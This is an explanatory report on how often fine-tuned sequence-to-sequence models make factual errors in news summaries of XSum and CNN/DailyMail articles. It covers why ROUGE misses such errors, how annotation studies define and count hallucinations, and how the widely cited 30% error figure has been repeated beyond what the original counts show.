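# Factual errors in news summaries from fine-tuned sequence-to-sequence models: how often they occur and how annotators count them

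## The models, the two news datasets and what counts as an error

Automatic summarization produces a short text that keeps the main information of a longer one. Extractive systems copy passages, usually whole sentences, from the source, while abstractive systems write new wording and so can state things the source does not support. After 2017, researchers usually built abstractive news summarizers by training an encoder-decoder network, also known as a sequence-to-sequence model, on many thousands of articles with human-written summaries. They or other researchers then checked the output against the articles and counted the errors. Most of those counts date from 2018 to 2023 and describe the models of that time. The published rates differ considerably, partly because the models and articles differ and partly because researchers defined errors differently.

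### How a model learns to summarize

The encoder turns the article into a list of numerical vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The decoder produces the summary from left to right. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens already in the summary to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding method, such as beam search, uses those probabilities to choose the summary's tokens.

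See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, set out the usual training recipe. The data pair each article with a reference summary, a text that a person wrote. During training the decoder receives the previous word of the reference, and the loss is the average negative log probability of the next one:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w^*_t \mid w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1},\,D)$$

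Here $D$ is the article, $w^*_t$ is the $t$-th word of the reference and $T$ is the reference's length. Minimizing this number makes the reference as probable as possible, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood.

The formula does not compare the summary with the article, which only helps to predict the reference. For example, the BBC's 2015 story *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* begins "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". One of the two datasets below uses that opening sentence as the reference and the rest of the story as the article. If a model in training gives "Conservatives" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that word is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 goes to "Tories", which would be true, or to "Greens", which would be false. A model even gets a lower loss for predicting "2016",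 although the article never mentions that year, only that the current mayor will step down "next year".

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that likelihood training "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". Whether it does depends on the reference summaries. A model trained to imitate them will mostly stick to the article if they do, but will learn to depart from it if they don't.

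Most of the models in the later counts begin with pretraining on general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on articles and summaries.

- T5, the subject of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), pretrains on about 750 GB of web text by filling in missing runs of words, and its baseline version has about 220 million parameters.
- For BART, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled the sentences and trained the network to rebuild the original.
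- PEGASUS, from Google, has a pretraining task closer to summarization: the network must write out whole sentences that its developers removed from a document.
- BERTS2S starts both its encoder and its decoder from the weights of BERT, an earlier network that fills in masked words but does not easily generate text on its own.

### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. A BBC story often opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the story's author and labeled in the page's HTML. Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary. The remaining text, which is the model's input, averages 431 words, and the summaries average 23. This made it easy to build a large dataset, but the journalist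 wrote the introduction to open the story, not to summarize the text below it, so the introduction may contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't.

CNN/DailyMail began as a question-answering dataset, and other researchers later adapted it for summarization. Its reference summaries are the "highlights" that CNN and the Daily Mail attach to their own stories, as *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019) explains. See and colleagues used a version with 287,226 training pairs, in which articles average 781 tokens and summaries average 56 tokens, or 3.75 sentences.

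The datasets differ most in how well a model can do by copying from the article. Narayan and colleagues found that 83% of the word pairs in XSum's reference summaries never occur in the article, against about 54% in both the CNN and the DailyMail parts of the other dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, copying the article's first three sentences scores 40.4 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference, while Lewis and colleagues' BART scores 44.2. On XSum, copying the opening scores 16.3 and BART scores 45.1.

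Models should make fewer errors on CNN/DailyMail, because copying whole sentences from an article leaves few chances to misstate them. Maynez and colleagues studied XSum partly because single sentences are easier to annotate. They argued that a problem with one-sentence summaries must also exist for longer ones, which are harder to model. That inference looks doubtful, because the longer summaries are much easier to produce by copying.

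### What ROUGE measures

Developers compare these models mainly by ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced as a cheap substitute for human judges. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the candidate summary:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{number of matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

Papers on neural summarizers usually report an F1 version of ROUGE, which also accounts for the share of the candidate's n-grams that match. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

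Lin's own toy example shows how ROUGE can miss a factual error. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares exactly one word pair with the reference. On ROUGE-L, the first scores 0.75, but the second still scores 0.5 even though it reverses who killed whom.

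Real model output can also score well on ROUGE while getting the facts wrong. Maynez and colleagues printed five model summaries of the Goldsmith story. One came from See and colleagues' pointer-generator, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article. It says that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" and ends with "to elect a new Conservative MP". The man, the party and the event are all wrong, but the summary's ROUGE-1 score is 45.7. Over the 500 articles in the study, this model averaged 30.0, and BERTS2S, the best of the five, averaged 38.4. The scorer reduces words to their stems, so that "mayor" matches "mayoral", and eight words then match. The reference has 16 words and the candidate 19, which gives 2 × 8 / (16 + 19) = 0.457.

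A false summary can score even higher. Copying the reference and changing "Conservatives" to "Greens" gives a ROUGE-1 score of 93.8, whereas the accurate summary that BERTS2S wrote of the same story scored 66.7.

These are single cases, but broader evidence is consistent with them. Across their annotated summaries, Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.197 between ROUGE-1 and human judgments of whether the article supported the summary, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues inserted one, two or three errors into XSum references and scored the results against the article. When the errors did not involve names or other entities, the average ROUGE-L score rose slightly with the number of errors, from 9.42 to 9.55, when it should have fallen.

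### Faithful, factual, intrinsic, extrinsic

ROUGE cannot detect these errors, so people have to find them, using agreed definitions. Maynez and colleagues define a summary as containing a hallucination if it has a span (a run of consecutive words) that the article does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article do not count as hallucinations. They call a summary faithful if it has no hallucinated spans.

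A claim is factual if it is true in the world, whether or not the article says so. The "2016" in the Goldsmith reference is factual but unfaithful. A faithful summary can also contain factual errors if it repeats mistakes from the article. Gabriel and colleagues use "factuality" to mean grounding in the source, which this report calls faithfulness.

Maynez and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article does not contain. They classify some of the wrong words in the five Goldsmith summaries, and their definitions are enough to classify most of the others.

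In the pointer-generator summary, "Nigel" is an extrinsic error because the name does not appear in the article. "UKIP leader" is intrinsic because the article does mention UKIP, as a party that had already picked another candidate and whose supporters Goldsmith hoped to win over. The claim that he "has been elected" mayor is also intrinsic, since he had only won a party primary, with 70% of the 9,227 votes, and the election was still to come. The final words, about electing a new Conservative MP, barely make sense. They may be a garbled version of the article's remark that a Goldsmith victory would trigger a by-election, and it is not obvious how an annotator should classify them.

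TConvS2S is the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues published with XSum. Its summary describes Goldsmith as "Former London mayoral candidate", which is an intrinsic error. The rest of the sentence, that he "has been chosen to stand in the London mayoral election", is correct. Without the word "former", the whole sentence would be clumsy but accurate.

**TranS2S** has the same kind of architecture as BERTS2S but no pretraining. Its summary calls Sadiq Khan "Former London mayor", which is also an intrinsic error. The rest of the sentence, which says Khan "has been chosen as the candidate to be the next mayor of London", has some support because the article mentions that he won the Labour nomination a month earlier. The summary is about the wrong man, but that is a failure of relevance, and Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to ignore a summary's general quality.

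**GPT-Tuned** is a fine-tuned GPT model that has only a decoder, so it falls outside the encoder-decoder family. Its summary describes "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", a person who does not exist (extrinsic), and his "bid to become Labour's candidate" (intrinsic, since Labour is in the article but has nothing to do with Goldsmith's bid). The summary also dates the election to 2016, which is extrinsic but true.

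BERTS2S generated the summary "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." This contains no errors, because omitting the party and the year does not count as hallucination.

These labels depend on how the two types are defined. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the same terms but defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as one that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Under these definitions, "Nigel" arguably changes from extrinsic to intrinsic, because the article gives the man's first name as Zac. "Former London mayoral candidate" arguably changes from intrinsic to extrinsic, because the article does not say whether Goldsmith had ever stood before. A study's split between intrinsic and extrinsic errors therefore means little without its exact definitions.

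### What a count has to settle

The error rate depends on whether annotators count summaries or spans. GPT-Tuned's sentence is one faulty summary, but it contains two false spans and a third that is unsupported but true. Annotators can also divide the same text into spans differently. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, which documents the data that Maynez and colleagues released, shows a record in which one annotator marked an entire sentence about the golfer Rory McIlroy as a single extrinsic span. Another annotator might have split it into three. Counting whole summaries avoids this problem, but it makes longer summaries more likely to count as faulty. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a one-sentence summary would be wrong 10% of the time and a three-sentence summary 27% of the time.

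What counts as an error also depends on whether annotators check a summary against the article alone or against real-world facts. "2016" is an error by the first standard but not by the second. Maynez and colleagues used both in turn. Annotators first marked the spans that the article did not support. In a second task, they judged whether each summary with such a span was true or false, and could consult Wikipedia and Google Search. Maynez and colleagues accept added background knowledge as long as it is correct. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers in the field are warier of such additions, because readers cannot check them against the source.

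Annotators also disagree, so a study needs a rule for combining their judgments. Maynez and colleagues collected three judgments on each of 2,500 summaries (four model summaries and the reference for each of 500 articles) and counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. If only two had marked "former London mayoral candidate", the summary would have counted as faithful, whereas a majority rule would have made it an error. In the true-or-false task, the researchers counted an unfaithful summary as factual only if all three annotators agreed that it was. Requiring unanimity therefore lowers the number of summaries counted as unfaithful but raises the share of unfaithful summaries counted as false.

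## Studies that ask whether a summary is correct, yes or no

The simplest way to get an error rate is to label each summary, or each sentence in it, as supported by the source or not. Four research groups did this between 2017 and 2020. Papers still cite one of their results, that about 30% of summaries contain a factual error, usually without describing the conditions under which it was measured.

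### Headlines from single sentences

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) made the earliest of these counts in *Faithful to the Original*. They used Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news story with the story's headline, so the model compresses about 31 words into about eight rather than summarizing a whole article. They ran 100 randomly chosen test sentences through a standard recurrent encoder-decoder network they had built and sorted the outputs by hand. They marked 68 as faithful, 27 as fake and 5 as unclear, meaning too incomplete to judge.

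In one source sentence, the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims "was postponed" after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees. In the model's headline, the Muslims themselves are postponed and the agency pulls out of Bosnia. Cao and colleagues found this mistake typical of the network, which tends to treat the nouns near a verb as that verb's subject and object.

They then tested a model of their own, which also reads a list of short facts that a parser extracts from the sentence. It produced 87 faithful headlines, 6 fake and 7 unclear, which they describe as an 80% cut in fake summaries. That figure excludes the unclear headlines. If those count as failures, the total falls from 32 to 13, a cut of 59%. The sample of 100 is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 27% runs from roughly 19% to 36%.

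### Summaries of whole articles

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, asked crowd workers whether summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles were correct. They took 100 test summaries from each of three systems. Workers saw the full article beside the summary and labeled each summary sentence correct, incorrect or unclear, "given the information in the article". Nine workers labeled each summary, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable workers. A summary counted as incorrect if it contained at least one incorrect sentence.

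The pointer-generator of See and colleagues, with an added mechanism against repetition, had errors in 8% of its summaries. A system by Chen and Bansal, which selects sentences and then rewrites them, had errors in 26%. The "bottom-up" system of Gehrmann and colleagues, which first picks out the words it may copy, had errors in 25%. Falke and colleagues attribute the gap to rewording, because the pointer-generator copies more. Length doesn't explain it, since the bottom-up summaries were the shortest of the three. The pointer-generator also had the lowest ROUGE scores, so a developer choosing by ROUGE would have picked one of the other two systems, which had about three times as many faulty summaries.

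The same paper gives a figure of 42.1% for Chen and Bansal's system, but it covers only the 107 of 200 validation articles for which a sample of five candidate summaries included both a correct and an incorrect one. It should therefore not be quoted as the system's overall error rate.

In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) themselves read 200 randomly sampled articles, each with a summary from a randomly chosen abstractive model. They looked only for factual errors and found them in 60 summaries, or 30%. The models appear to be the ten whose CNN/DailyMail outputs they analyze elsewhere in the paper. The paper doesn't break the result down by model, so the 30% may average over models with error rates as far apart as Falke's 8% and 26%.

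Later that year, the same group labeled 1,434 summary sentences to test FactCC, an automatic classifier of factual consistency (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*). The sentences came from summaries by the same ten models, and the group labeled them itself because crowd workers' labels were too unreliable. The paper gives no error rate, but *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that 85.0% of the examples are labeled "consistent", which leaves 15% with errors.

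One group, apparently using the same ten models, found error rates of both 30% and 15%. The figures are compatible because the first counts summaries and the second counts sentences. If 15% of sentences contained errors, independently of one another, then 28% of two-sentence summaries and 39% of three-sentence summaries would contain at least one. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) gives the rate in the validation part of the sentence data as 14% of "generated summaries" rather than of sentences, which makes the models' error rate look about half what it was in the count of 200 summaries.

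### The same system at 25% and 52%

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, also wanted labels to test an automatic method, QAGS, which generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. They collected judgments on 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from the bottom-up system and 239 XSum summaries from BART, the only fine-tuned pretrained model in any of these studies. Three crowd workers decided whether each summary sentence was factually consistent with the article and had to briefly explain each decision, and the majority answer became the label.

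Wang and colleagues then averaged the labels over the sentences of each summary, so a summary with one inconsistent sentence out of three scores 0.67. They did not publish an error rate, but one can be calculated from *TRUE* (2022), which compares consistency metrics and converts eleven annotated datasets to yes/no labels. *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence is. By this rule, 48.1% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 48.5% of the XSum summaries are consistent, so the error rate is about 52% on both.

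The 52% figure for BART probably understates how often the model departs from the article. Workers struggled to spot errors without the facts that appear only in the reference summary, so Wang and colleagues put the reference back at the top of each XSum article. With the reference included, "2016" in the Goldsmith story would have counted as supported.

The CNN/DailyMail result is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Falke and colleagues found errors in 25% of the bottom-up system's summaries and 8% of the pointer-generator's. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reported 62% and 26% for the same two systems. Both studies used CNN/DailyMail and counted a summary as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect. They used different articles, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by sampling.

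Part of the explanation may lie in what annotators did with garbled text, which each team handled differently:

- Cao and colleagues gave it a category of its own.
- Falke and colleagues let workers answer "unclear", and a summary with unclear sentences but no incorrect ones still counted as correct.
- For the FactCC data, Kryściński and colleagues left unreadable sentences out.
- Wang and colleagues told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent.

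In Cao's 100 headlines, the error rate is 27% if the five unclear outputs count as acceptable, 28% if they are excluded, and 32% if they count as errors. A difference of that size would not double a rate, though the bottom-up system may have produced more broken sentences than Cao's network did. Wang's workers may have been stricter, or the two ways of merging votes may have given different results for doubtful sentences.

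### Where the 30 percent figure comes from

The familiar figure of about 30% comes from two counts of summaries with factual errors. Cao et al. found errors in 27 of 100 headlines, a rate they rounded to "nearly 30%", and Kryściński et al. found errors in 60 of 200 article summaries. Later papers often cite Cao et al. for claims that only the count by Kryściński et al. could support.

Cao's own paper was the first to generalize the result. Its abstract reports the problem in nearly 30% of the outputs of one system, but a later passage gives 30% as the share for summaries from "state-of-the-art s2s models". When Falke and colleagues cited the result, they specified that it concerned sentence summarization but changed "nearly 30%" to "up to 30%". In the FactCC paper, Kryściński and colleagues left out the task and wrote that up to 30% of summaries from abstractive models contain inconsistencies.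 They cited four papers: Cao's, Falke's, their own critical evaluation, and one on a system that wrote introductions to Wikipedia articles. Their figure was accurate as an upper limit on the three news counts, but it was not a typical rate, and it left out Falke's 8%.

Later papers mostly dropped the qualifications. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) repeats "almost 30%" for a state-of-the-art system without mentioning headlines. Pagnoni and colleagues begin by stating that about 30% of summaries have factual inconsistencies "despite advancements" in the field. They cite BART among the advancements and Cao for the 30%, although Cao's count is two years older than BART. In their own annotation, across both news datasets, the figure is 60%. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (2022)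 credits Cao and colleagues with showing that 30% of "model generated summaries" contain at least one factual error.

Ji and colleagues note that Falke's study covered three systems, then report that 25% of the summaries from state-of-the-art models contained hallucinations. But 25% is the rate for the bottom-up system alone, and the average over the three is about 20%.

In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) write that Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in "over 30%" of generated summaries. Maynez and colleagues reported them in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. "Over 30%" is technically true of 70%, but readers will likely take it to mean slightly more than 30%. Katwe and colleagues may have attributed the familiar 30% figure to the wrong paper. They may also have mistaken the share of summaries without errors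 for the share with errors, since Laban and colleagues summarize the same study as finding that standard systems stay consistent in only 20–30% of cases.

Other figures of 30% in this literature measure different things. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that about 30% of the entities (names and the like) a model generates are hallucinated, and that more than half of those are nonetheless true. Because this is a share of entities, it neither confirms nor contradicts an estimate of the share of summaries with errors.

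The original counts support only fairly narrow conclusions. Around 2018, one group of researchers judged that roughly 30% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries from abstractive models without large-scale pretraining contained factual errors, and one such model made factual errors in 27% of its headlines. Neither count included T5, BART, PEGASUS or the XSum dataset.

### What a single label hides

Yes/no labels suit anyone who needs to decide whether to block a faulty summary before it reaches readers. They also let researchers pool datasets from different teams, once the labels in each have been reduced to two. *TRUE* gives both reasons for using binary labels. It adds that machine translation turned to detailed error annotation only after years of progress had made coarse labels insufficient, and that text generators in 2022 had not reached that point on factual consistency. Binary labels can also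 rank systems if the same people judge every system on the same articles, as in Falke's comparison.

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how many errors a summary contains. In Wang's data, the bottom-up system and BART both have an error rate of 52%, but their summaries differ in length. BART wrote single sentences, so about half of its sentences were wrong. The bottom-up system's CNN/DailyMail summaries had about three sentences each, so independent errors in 22% of sentences would be enough to give the same rate. Labeling each sentence separately still doesn't count the errors within a sentence. Wang and colleagues print a one-sentence summary of the 2019 London Bridge attack that gets the attacker's first name wrong, moves the attack to a Cambridge University building and arms him with a fire extinguisher, which in the article a bystander used against him. That sentence gets the same "no"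 as one that says the activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 87 instead of 92.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how much harm an error could do. Kryściński and colleagues noticed that a reader could explain away some inconsistencies in their 200 summaries, but that others might have had severe consequences in print. One article was about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student gunman at a high school in Washington State. In the model's summary, Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". A table of error rates counts falsely accusing a named man of a school shooting the same as getting an age wrong. Pagnoni and colleagues cite such differences to argue that factuality needs several dimensions rather than one label.

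A yes-or-no label also doesn't show where the error is, which slows down checking. Kryściński and colleagues trained a second version of FactCC to highlight the words it classified as wrong in a summary sentence, along with the relevant passage in the article. In a test on 100 examples, annotators who saw the highlights finished 21% faster than those who had to find the words themselves.

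## Studies that mark the unsupported words

When annotators mark the words that an article does not support, instead of labeling the whole summary, researchers also learn the location, number and type of errors. Maynez and colleagues did this for XSum in the study that supplied the Goldsmith example. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large language models, uses 1,250 items from this data to test whether models can recognize a hallucinated summary.

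### Three judgments on each of 500 articles

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set of 11,334, because annotating all of them would have cost too much. They dropped GPT-Tuned, which scored far below the other models on ROUGE. That left the journalists' reference summaries and four systems: the pointer-generator, TConvS2S, TranS2S and BERTS2S. Of the four, only BERTS2S was pretrained.

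The annotators were fluent in English. The researchers trained them and ran two pilot studies with them on other articles. Three annotators then marked the unsupported spans in each summary and labeled each span intrinsic or extrinsic.

In the second task, the true-or-false check with outside sources, a summary counted as true only if evidence supported everything in it. The researchers left out the reference summaries, which they presumed to be factual, and the system summaries in which nobody had found a hallucination.

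The table gives the results under the study's unanimity rules as percentages of each system's summaries. The last row adds the unfaithful summaries that all three annotators judged true.

| Share of summaries (%) | Pointer-generator | TConvS2S | TranS2S | BERTS2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | 19.9 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 63.3 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 64.1 |
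| Either type | 75.3 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| Faithful | 24.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| Faithful or true | 27.3 | 26.9 | 25.3 | 34.7 |

About three in four summaries contained something the article did not support, mostly added material rather than garbled material from the article. The rate was no lower for the reference summaries written by journalists, at 76.9%.

These rates would be higher under a looser rule. The second task covered 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries, or 93%, but the rates in the table correspond to only about 1,530, or 77%. In the other 340 or so, presumably either only one or two annotators marked something, or all three did but had no marked word in common.

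Maynez and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes summaries more faithful, but their evidence is thin. BERTS2S beats the pointer-generator on faithfulness by 2.2 percentage points, or 11 summaries in 500, which could easily be chance. They also found no significant difference between any two of the four systems in the rate of intrinsic errors. The evidence for pretraining is stronger on truth, where BERTS2S leads by 7.4 points, but 5.2 of those points come from summaries that added information that was not in the article but happened to be right.

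Incoherent writing doesn't seem to explain the high hallucination rates either. The annotators marked incoherent words in a separate task. All three agreed on at least one such word in 20.3% of the pointer-generator's summaries and 9.5% of BERTS2S's, yet the two systems have similar hallucination rates. Across all the summaries, the rank correlation between incoherence and faithfulness had a magnitude of only 0.067.

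### Counting the spans

The study also reports how many spans the annotators marked, but its averages are easy to misread. BERTS2S has 3.04 extrinsic and 1.06 intrinsic spans per document, with an average length of 6.12 words. Read literally, these figures imply about 25 unsupported words in an average summary, which is implausible because XSum's references average only 23 words and more than a quarter of BERTS2S's summaries are reportedly entirely faithful. The pointer-generator's figures are even stranger, with 12,075 words in extrinsic spans alone, or 24 per summary.

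The totals make sense if they pool the marks of all three annotators, so that a phrase all three marked counts three times. The released data fit this reading. According to the Hugging Face data card, each of the 11,185 rows holds a span and the ID of the annotator who marked it. The paper reports 10,401 spans, and merging the three annotators' marks would have left far fewer.

Dividing by three gives more plausible numbers:

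| System | Intrinsic spans, total | Extrinsic spans, total | Extrinsic spans per annotator and summary | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 625 | 1,424 | 0.95 | 8.48 |
| TConvS2S | 518 | 1,556 | 1.04 | 8.44 |
| TranS2S | 589 | 1,556 | 1.04 | 7.39 |
| BERTS2S | 530 | 1,520 | 1.01 | 6.12 |

A typical annotator therefore marked about one extrinsic span per summary, and an intrinsic span in roughly every third one. (The paper prints an average of 1.35 intrinsic spans per document for the pointer-generator, but 625 spans over 500 summaries make 1.25. The other averages match their totals, so this is probably a misprint.)

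Which system adds the most unsupported material depends on whether one counts summaries, spans or words. The pointer-generator has slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BERTS2S, and fewer extrinsic spans, but those spans contain 30% more words. Maynez and colleagues take this to mean that BERTS2S's hallucinations are more local, a wrong name or place rather than a wrong clause.

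Span length depends partly on how annotators handle a summary that misses the article's point. Meng Cao, Yue Dong and Jackie Cheung reused these labels for *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) and noticed that annotators often marked the entire sentence in such cases, including names that the article supported. A system that misses the point more often will therefore have longer marked spans, even if it doesn't invent more.

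### Entity labels for BART

Cao, Dong and Cheung avoided having to decide where a span begins and ends by labeling only entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers. They used BART to summarize 800 random XSum test articles, extracted 2,838 entities from the summaries, and labeled each one with the help of three graduate students.

The labelers first checked whether the article implied the entity in its context. If not, they searched for it online. They counted an entity as non-factual if they could neither confirm nor refute it. They put entities that resulted from misusing the article's content into a separate class, called intrinsic.

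| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or unverifiable | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic | 55 | 1.9% |

One article described a chameleon that a dog walker had found at Marl Park, and BART wrote that the park was in Cardiff. The article doesn't mention Cardiff, but the park is there, so "Cardiff" counts as a factual hallucination. In a summary about the first anniversary of the Sydney siege, BART placed the siege at "the Waverley cafe", a name that is wrong and doesn't appear in the article. In a summary about a collapsed power station, "Swansea" is an intrinsic hallucination. The article names Swansea as the home of one of the victims, but BART made it the location of the plant.

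The paper's claim that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual is true only of the extrinsic ones (441 of 862, or 51%). Including the 55 intrinsic entities lowers the share to 48%.

### Nine in ten false, or only half

Maynez and colleagues reported the opposite, with over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries being erroneous. This holds for the four systems combined, where only about 6% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination passed the truth check. For BERTS2S, the figure is slightly too high. The paper states that 6.6% of that system's hallucinations were factual, but its appendix shows that 6.6% is a share of all 500 summaries. Among the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, the share is 10.3%, so just under 90% were erroneous.

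The share judged true still differs widely, from 10% for BERTS2S to 51% for BART. The two studies tested different models, counted different units and used different rules.

BART is the later model, and the trend within the older study suggests that better models' additions are more often true, since the same share is only 3.5% for the pointer-generator. Maynez and colleagues attribute BERTS2S's higher share to pretraining on large amounts of text, but the results for BART complicate that explanation. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail to predict a missing entity from the article and the rest of the summary. For many of BART's true additions, the XSum model gave the entity a high probability and the CNN/DailyMail model a low one. This suggests that BART learned many of these facts from XSum's training summaries. If so, BART is better at retaining or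 applying facts that the older systems were also trained on, and pretraining may help with that.

The unit of counting probably matters at least as much. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, print a snippet from BART that mentions "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The article gave neither "Wayne" nor "Manchester City", and only "Wayne" is correct. Annotators counting entities would mark half of the additions as true, while annotators counting summaries, as in the older study, would mark the whole sentence as false. If each added entity had a 51% chance of being true, independently of the others, a summary with two of them would be entirely true 26% of the time, and one with three only 13%. A summary can also be false without any false entity, as when it says a candidate "has been elected" before the election has taken place.

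Neither study treats an unverifiable claim as true. The older study's unanimity rule for hallucinations may have filtered out many harmless additions. An annotator can easily overlook a politician's first name, or decide that the article implies it, while an invented event is harder to miss. The unanimity rule for truth probably had less effect, because the annotators agreed closely on which claims were true (about 0.9 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect).

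Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Cao and Wang do provide a useful cross-check on the unit of counting. They had two experienced annotators mark spans in BART and PEGASUS summaries of 150 articles from each news dataset, with a separate label, "world knowledge", for additions that Wikipedia confirmed. Even when those additions were not counted as errors, 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. So the same model can be right about half of the entities it adds and still put something false or unverifiable in most of its summaries.

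The 58.7% is also very close to the 57.5% for BERTS2S, which is the 64.1% with an extrinsic hallucination minus the 6.6% that were true. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Cao and Wang's annotators settled disagreements by discussion, which is likely to catch more errors than requiring three people to mark the same word independently. BART may therefore compare better with BERTS2S than these figures suggest, but they give little reason to think that the newer model had mostly solved the problem.

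### Whether a true addition is an error

Whether true additions count as errors matters more in some data than in others. Accepting them lowers BERTS2S's error rate only from 73.1% to 65.3%, but cuts the rate for BART's entities by about half, from 32.3% to 16.8%.

Maynez and colleagues defend true additions, arguing that people naturally draw on what they know when they write summaries. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. Cao, Dong and Cheung make a similar case with an article that uses only the name "Mr Juncker". BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is more useful to a reader who doesn't follow EU politics.

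The usual objection to additions is that readers can't check them against the article. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) try to answer this by finding a source for the additions. In one example, the article describes a fire in Wimblington, and the reference summary places it in Cambridgeshire, which the article never mentions. Wikidata, a public database of facts, links the village to the county. A fine-tuned T5 model had put the fire in Oxfordshire, and a second model with access to such links corrected the error.

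Checking additions against Wikidata works for only some of them. In XSum's references, 59.9% of the place names do not occur in the article, and Dong and colleagues could reach 31.6% of those by following a single Wikidata link from something the article mentions. Longer chains of links added almost nothing. Wikidata also changes over time. In 2022 it listed Joe Biden as the US president, which is wrong for XSum's BBC articles, all published by 2017. A label of "true" therefore needs a date, unlike a label that records whether the article supports a sentence.

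Another problem with tolerating additions is that true ones come with false ones, so tolerance makes sense only if someone can separate the two. BART added 441 true entities and 421 false or unverifiable ones, so an entity that isn't in the article has roughly even odds of being correct.

The model's own probabilities help somewhat in identifying which entities are factual. In the Rooney snippet, BART gave the first token of "Wayne" a probability of 0.92 and the first token of "Manchester City" only 0.10. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained a classifier on similar probabilities from separate models that filled in a masked entity with and without the article. It classified entities as factual or not with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a crude rule that rejects every entity missing from the article.

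They then used the classifier to penalize a summarizer during training for entities the classifier labeled false. The share of factual entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share of true additions from 21.4% to 24.0%. The same classifier measured these shares, however, so the summarizer may partly have learned to produce entities that the classifier labels true, whether or not they are. Two independent automatic metrics also improved, but by only 0.6 and 2.7 points on 100-point scales.

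Some current work takes a strict approach. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to reject any summary sentence with information not present in the source, and to choose "not faithful" when in doubt. Under this rule, "Cardiff" and "the Waverley cafe" get the same label. The rule is reasonable for checking whether a summarizer stays within its source, but it is a poor measure of how often readers are misinformed.

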